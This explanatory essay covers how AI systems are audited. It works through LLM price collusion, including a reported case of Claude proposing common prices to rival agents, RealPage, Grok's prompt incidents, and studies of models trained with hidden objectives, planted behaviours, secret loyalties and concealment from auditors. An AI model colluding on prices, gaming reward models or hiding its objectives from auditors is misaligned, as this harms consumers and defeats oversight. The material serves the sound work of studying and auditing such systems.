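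Much of the objection about speed does not apply to language models, because they start with general knowledge of business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised 2025), had GPT-4 set prices in a market like Calvano's. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. None of the instructions mentioned collusion, but models told not to undermine their profitability charged more than models reminded that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. An auditor who read either instruction would probably have approved it.

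In other experiments, the models could communicate. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues found that simulated sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and that some models were more inclined to collude than others. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run simulated businesses, reported that Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, had proposed common prices to its competitors, and they had agreed. The models were competing to run vending machines, and Claude had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

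That is an ordinary price-fixing agreement. An investigator would find the usual evidence of one in the messages between the models, not in the code that connects them to the vending machines. The simulated businesses had no lawyers or real customers, so the test is a poor guide to how often this would happen in practice. But it does suggest that a company using such a model to set prices should keep the model's messages as carefully as Regulation AT would have required trading firms to keep their logs.

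### RealPage and rivals' rents

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to large American landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued it for helping landlords avoid competing with each other. They alleged that landlords gave RealPage private information about their buildings, including the rents tenants had agreed to pay, and that the software used this information to recommend rents to competing landlords nearby.

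The alleged harm here started with a decision by someone at RealPage to feed in competitors' private data, not with a program learning by trial and error. That decision should be visible in the design documents and in the code that fetches the data. An inspector could trace the model's inputs without having to understand the whole model.

The government's complaint quoted RealPage as saying that "a rising tide raises all ships", which helped to show the program's purpose. RealPage denied breaking the law, and argued that landlords were free to reject its recommendations and that the software sometimes recommended lower rents. Inspecting the code could help to test part of that defence, for example by showing whether the program made recommendations harder to reject than to accept. Usage records would show how often landlords rejected them.

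Neither documents nor code could show how much more tenants paid. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, by the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, estimates that coordination through pricing software added about $25 a month to the average rent in buildings that used it. In December 2024, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers put the figure at $70. Both estimates rely on modelling what rents would have been without coordination, and the wide gap between them shows how much they depend on the assumptions used.

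RealPage and the Justice Department agreed to settle in November 2025, subject to a judge's approval. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty. The settlement bars its software from using competitors' private data when recommending rents, but RealPage may still train its models on such data once they are at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents or aligned competitors' prices, and a court-appointed monitor will check that it complies.

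A monitor can verify much of this by inspection, including whether the code that recommends a rent requests a competitor's private data. Checking the 12-month rule also requires the training records, because a finished model doesn't show how old its data were. But a program can comply with all these terms and still help to keep rents high. The programs in Calvano's experiment had no private data about each other, and they learned from publicly visible prices to avoid competing.

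## Grok and language models: when behaviour lies in prompts and learned parameters

Calvano's pricing programs stored what they had learned in a table that an inspector could read. The language model behind a chatbot has billions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them what it will say about South Africa or Adolf Hitler. Most chatbots also get a system prompt, a set of standing text instructions placed before the user's message. A company can change the parameters or the prompt without changing the program that runs the chatbot.

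### One program, 56 models

In outline, that program is very short:

```
text = SYSTEM_PROMPT + user_message
while not finished(text):
    probabilities = model.next_token(text)
    text = text + choose(probabilities)
```

The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The program chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Suppose a user asks which airline to fly with. Under one set of learned parameters, the name of a particular airline might have a 1% chance of coming next, and under another set a 60% chance. Replacing the first set with the second would make the system promote that airline without any change to the code.

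For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave extra training to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available Meta model with about 70 billion parameters, to produce 56 versions. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing the regulation of AI or secretly favouring a particular country. The same program can run the original and all 56 versions, so its source code doesn't reveal the planted behaviour to an inspector. The system prompt doesn't reveal it either, because it only describes the model as a fictitious product called PRISM-4.

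### The off-topic posts of May 2025

Besides labelling posts for X's feed, xAI's Grok works as a chatbot that replies in public when a user tags it in a post. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt that bypassed its review process at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI didn't say who made the change, but it promised tighter controls and published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

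This case is about as easy as inspection gets, because the instruction was in ordinary language and anyone who could see the live prompt would have spotted it without knowing how to program. But someone with only the code that loads the prompt would have seen nothing wrong.

Few companies let outsiders see even the system prompt. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reported in July that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no system prompts for their most advanced systems. xAI was therefore more open than most of its competitors.

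An earlier episode had already suggested that a prompt might not fully explain Grok's behaviour. Grok had named Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, and then its answers changed. xAI admitted that somebody had edited the prompt to shield the two men, and attributed the edit to an employee who had come from OpenAI. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer even after xAI removed the edit. Something else must have contributed, perhaps a change to the model or to the web pages it was finding, but nobody could identify it by reading the prompt.

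### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI updated Grok's published prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the new version included instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. According to Fortune (2025), such claims had to be substantiated, and the prompt also included instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

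People who had read the published prompt thought its line about political incorrectness had caused the behaviour. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* reports that Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council suggested this. The company seemed to confirm it by deleting the line late that day.

xAI's own explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported, was different. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update had changed some code "upstream" of Grok, which handles text before the model receives it. The changed code began adding a set of old instructions that the company had stopped using. This went on for 16 hours, until xAI switched Grok off on X the next afternoon.

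The full statement, which the Dutch page *Groks instructies* reproduces, lists the added instructions. xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see whether a behaviour stops, to find out which instructions had caused the behaviour. It identified three. The first was to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second was to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply. The third was to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and avoid repeating what the post had already said. xAI said these instructions led Grok to match threads that were full of hate speech.

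An inspector would probably have questioned the line about causing offence but approved the other two, which could appear in any friendly chatbot's instructions. Even xAI, which had the code, the complete prompt and the model, needed experiments to identify the lines that mattered.

### Comparing the published and the active instructions

The prompts that xAI published in May described Grok as "extremely skeptical", according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. The added instructions did too, but xAI did not blame that line. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending people never appeared in the history of the published prompts. For those 16 hours, Grok was running on a longer prompt than the genuine one outsiders had been studying.

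This is the build verification problem applied to text instead of a program. Staff were copying the prompts across by hand, so Willison proposed that xAI automatically update the public copy whenever a new prompt goes live. That would have helped with ordinary edits, but it might not have caught this one because the extra instructions came from other code, not an edit to the prompt file.

Reading that other code would have been useful, because someone tracing how Grok's prompt is put together could have found the old instructions and, after the update, the path that added them. Knight Capital's losses likewise began when a change reactivated code the company had stopped using. But to predict sixteen hours of praise for Hitler, the reader would have needed to run the complete prompt through the model on threads like the ones Grok was answering.

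xAI has an obvious interest in blaming an accident instead of the line it had just published deliberately, and its statement promised to release the new prompt but not the upstream code. One later event supports its account. On 15 July the company went back to a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, which it would hardly have done if it thought that permission had caused the disaster.

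The claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" is harder to accept as it stands. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes a 12 July post in which Musk said he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both statements can be partly true. The added instructions set off the behaviour, and the learned parameters determined what an "engaging" reply to a hateful thread would look like. Giving the same instructions and threads to other companies' models would have shown how much of the behaviour was due to Grok's own training.

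### Replaying old prompts

A published history of prompts lets outsiders run that sort of experiment on Grok. The New York Times put 41 political questions, written by NORC at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the prompts xAI had used at different times, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the results. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the 16 May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

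The version that xAI sells to businesses, which had no such prompt, gave much more neutral answers. If the underlying model stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the prompts caused the shift. There is also evidence that the shift was intended. In June, Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, and promised a fix. Reading the prompts and testing the system's answers takes little effort, but this method only works for instructions that the company has disclosed.

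Some behaviour has no corresponding instruction. Users of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. They could see this because the app displayed some of the model's intermediate reasoning, including a search for Musk's views on immigration. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* points out that the published prompt did not mention Musk and called for sources representing all sides.

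According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), when Grok was asked "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was Grok 4, made by xAI, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. When asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about its own posts from the previous week and answered "MechaHitler". xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis. The prompt history therefore records the fix, but the cause lay in what the model had learned and, for the surname, in live web pages.

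### The altered photographs of 2026

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to show them undressed or in sexual poses. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate established the harm by counting outputs alone, separately estimating that Grok had created and publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

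xAI's safety guidelines, published on GitHub, banned help that was clearly intended to create or distribute child sexual abuse material. But Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* found that they also told Grok to assume good intent when users asked for images of young women, and that xAI had not updated them for two months. This is good evidence of how careful the company was, but it doesn't show what other filters stood between a request and an image, or whether they worked. Riana Pfefferkorn, an outside expert whom PBS interviewed for *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, said she could not see Grok's internal safety systems.

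Asking a chatbot how it will behave is no substitute for examining the system. Ashley St. Clair, who sued over images of herself, told PBS that Grok wrote that she did not consent to the images and that it would stop producing them, but then produced more.

European regulators mostly asked for documents. On 8 January 2026, the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year, according to Reuters' *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* (2026). Later that month, the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report beforehand.

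Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents supposedly showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Inspecting xAI's source code would not reveal what the risk reports said or how many people worked on safety, though both bear directly on whether the company took reasonable precautions.

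Britain's regulator, Ofcom, also tested the service. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that it used its formal powers to gather extensive information. In February and March its researchers also used their own accounts and devices to examine X and Grok on X, which Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* calls a behavioural audit. By then Ofcom had decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, so its case concerns the platform and not the company that trained the model. That case was still open in October, and the Commission's was still open in early December.

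Neither regulator mentions source code or learned parameters in its announcements. That seems reasonable for these cases, because the legal question is whether X assessed a risk and acted on it, and the evidence for that is in reports, emails and test results.

### Training data and training records

Vergnolle mentions another accusation, that xAI trained its model on child sexual abuse material. An inspector couldn't settle this by reading the prompt or the code that runs Grok. With the training data, an inspector could check the files against the fingerprints of known abuse images and get a fairly clear answer. Training data can also reveal what a model had too few examples of, as it did for young people in Rotterdam.

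Companies guard this material closely. A California law requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In March, Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that a judge had declined to block the law while the case continues. The dispute then went to a federal appeals court, where the Knight Institute argues for more disclosure (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

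The law requires much less disclosure than an auditor would need. A summary could show that a model was trained partly on posts on X, which would help to explain its tone, but not whether any particular image was in the training data. Even with the complete data, an auditor could not determine how the finished model behaves, because its behaviour depends heavily on which answers the company rewarded during training.

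Training records fill some of that gap. They can show what staff rewarded, which tests they ran, what the tests found and who approved the release. They are the best place to look for intent. If a company had rewarded its model for agreeing with the owner, the records might show this even if the public prompt instructed the model to be neutral. However, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that documentation and logs are frequently incomplete, partly because developers working on several projects at once regard them as optional. The EU's AI Act will require such records for high-risk systems once the postponed duties take effect.

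### The case for more than queries

The best-known argument for opening up the models themselves is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024). At the time, outside auditors of the leading systems could mostly just send them questions and observe the answers. Casper and colleagues distinguish this black-box access from three other kinds:

| Access | What the auditor gets |
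|---|---|
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words |
| White-box | The learned parameters, the numbers the model computes while it runs, and the ability to train it further |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results |

It is telling that source code appears in the last row, as background information about how a company built and deployed the model.

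There are usually too many possible inputs to test a system thoroughly with queries, and this problem is extreme for language models. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of just 20 tokens. An auditor who gets a refusal also can't tell whether it came from the model or from a filter around it. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

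With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of finding them by trial and error. The auditor can also train the model further on a few examples, which can reveal a dangerous ability that it normally doesn't display. Casper and colleagues suggest that companies could allow this without letting anyone copy the parameters, by running the auditors' programs on company machines.

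Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, defend black-box queries because they expose no trade secrets, cost less, and still work after the company retrains the model. Their further claim that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the AI would behave in practice is too strong. Volkswagen's engine software behaved differently when it detected a test, and a model can learn to do the same. But Cen and Alur concede that queries reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices, and agree that wider access can help, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

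### Looking for planted behaviour

Marks and colleagues tested this question experimentally in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. The researchers taught a language model about supposed errors in this scoring, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit them. This gave the model a hidden objective of getting high scores, whether or not its answers served the user.

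Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had its learned parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send queries and failed to find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data and using sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to label. They also included having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because it had learned to conceal the objective only in its own role. The experiment showed that such an audit can succeed, but with only one team lacking access, it is weak evidence that access made the difference. The training data also contained documents that described the scoring errors outright, which a real company's data might not.

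AuditBench repeats the exercise on a much larger scale, with an AI agent in place of the human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 question each of the 56 models and then make ten guesses about its planted behaviour. They counted a run as a success if any guess was right, and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
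|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many prompts asking the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words were already written | 51.6% |
| A tool that adjusts the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best cases, another model generated the prompts. When the agent had to write them itself, the same techniques did no better than chat.

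The tools that look inside the model did worse than the best of those that don't. This need not contradict Casper or Marks, because an auditor with white-box access can also use every black-box method, so the extra access can't hurt unless the auditor uses it badly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often neglected a tool, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into the right guess. None of the tools they describe let the agent search the training data, which three of Marks's teams could do. The three best techniques need more control than most chat apps give their users, so a regulator limited to an ordinary account on X could not use them.

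The tools' success also depended heavily on how the model was trained. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. The tools helped much less when the model had learned the behaviour from example conversations, and almost not at all if it had also had the stronger of two kinds of training not to disclose it. Real chatbots learn much of their behaviour from examples, so the harder cases are probably more realistic.

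These figures don't measure how often an auditor would clear a harmless model. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and nine of its ten guesses could be wrong without penalty. In a real investigation, each wrong guess would be an accusation that somebody had to check. A stronger investigator might do better, but Haiku 4.5 missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs even with the best tool on this benchmark.

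Behaviour that appears only in narrow circumstances is even harder to detect. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that audits relying on queries missed a model's hidden loyalty unless the auditors already knew whom it served. The scanner for Volkswagen's test detector also depended on prior suspicion, although with Grok, Musk would be an obvious person to check first. Full access would give auditors more places to look, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can hide a trigger in certain kinds of model so that no feasible inspection of the learned parameters will find it.
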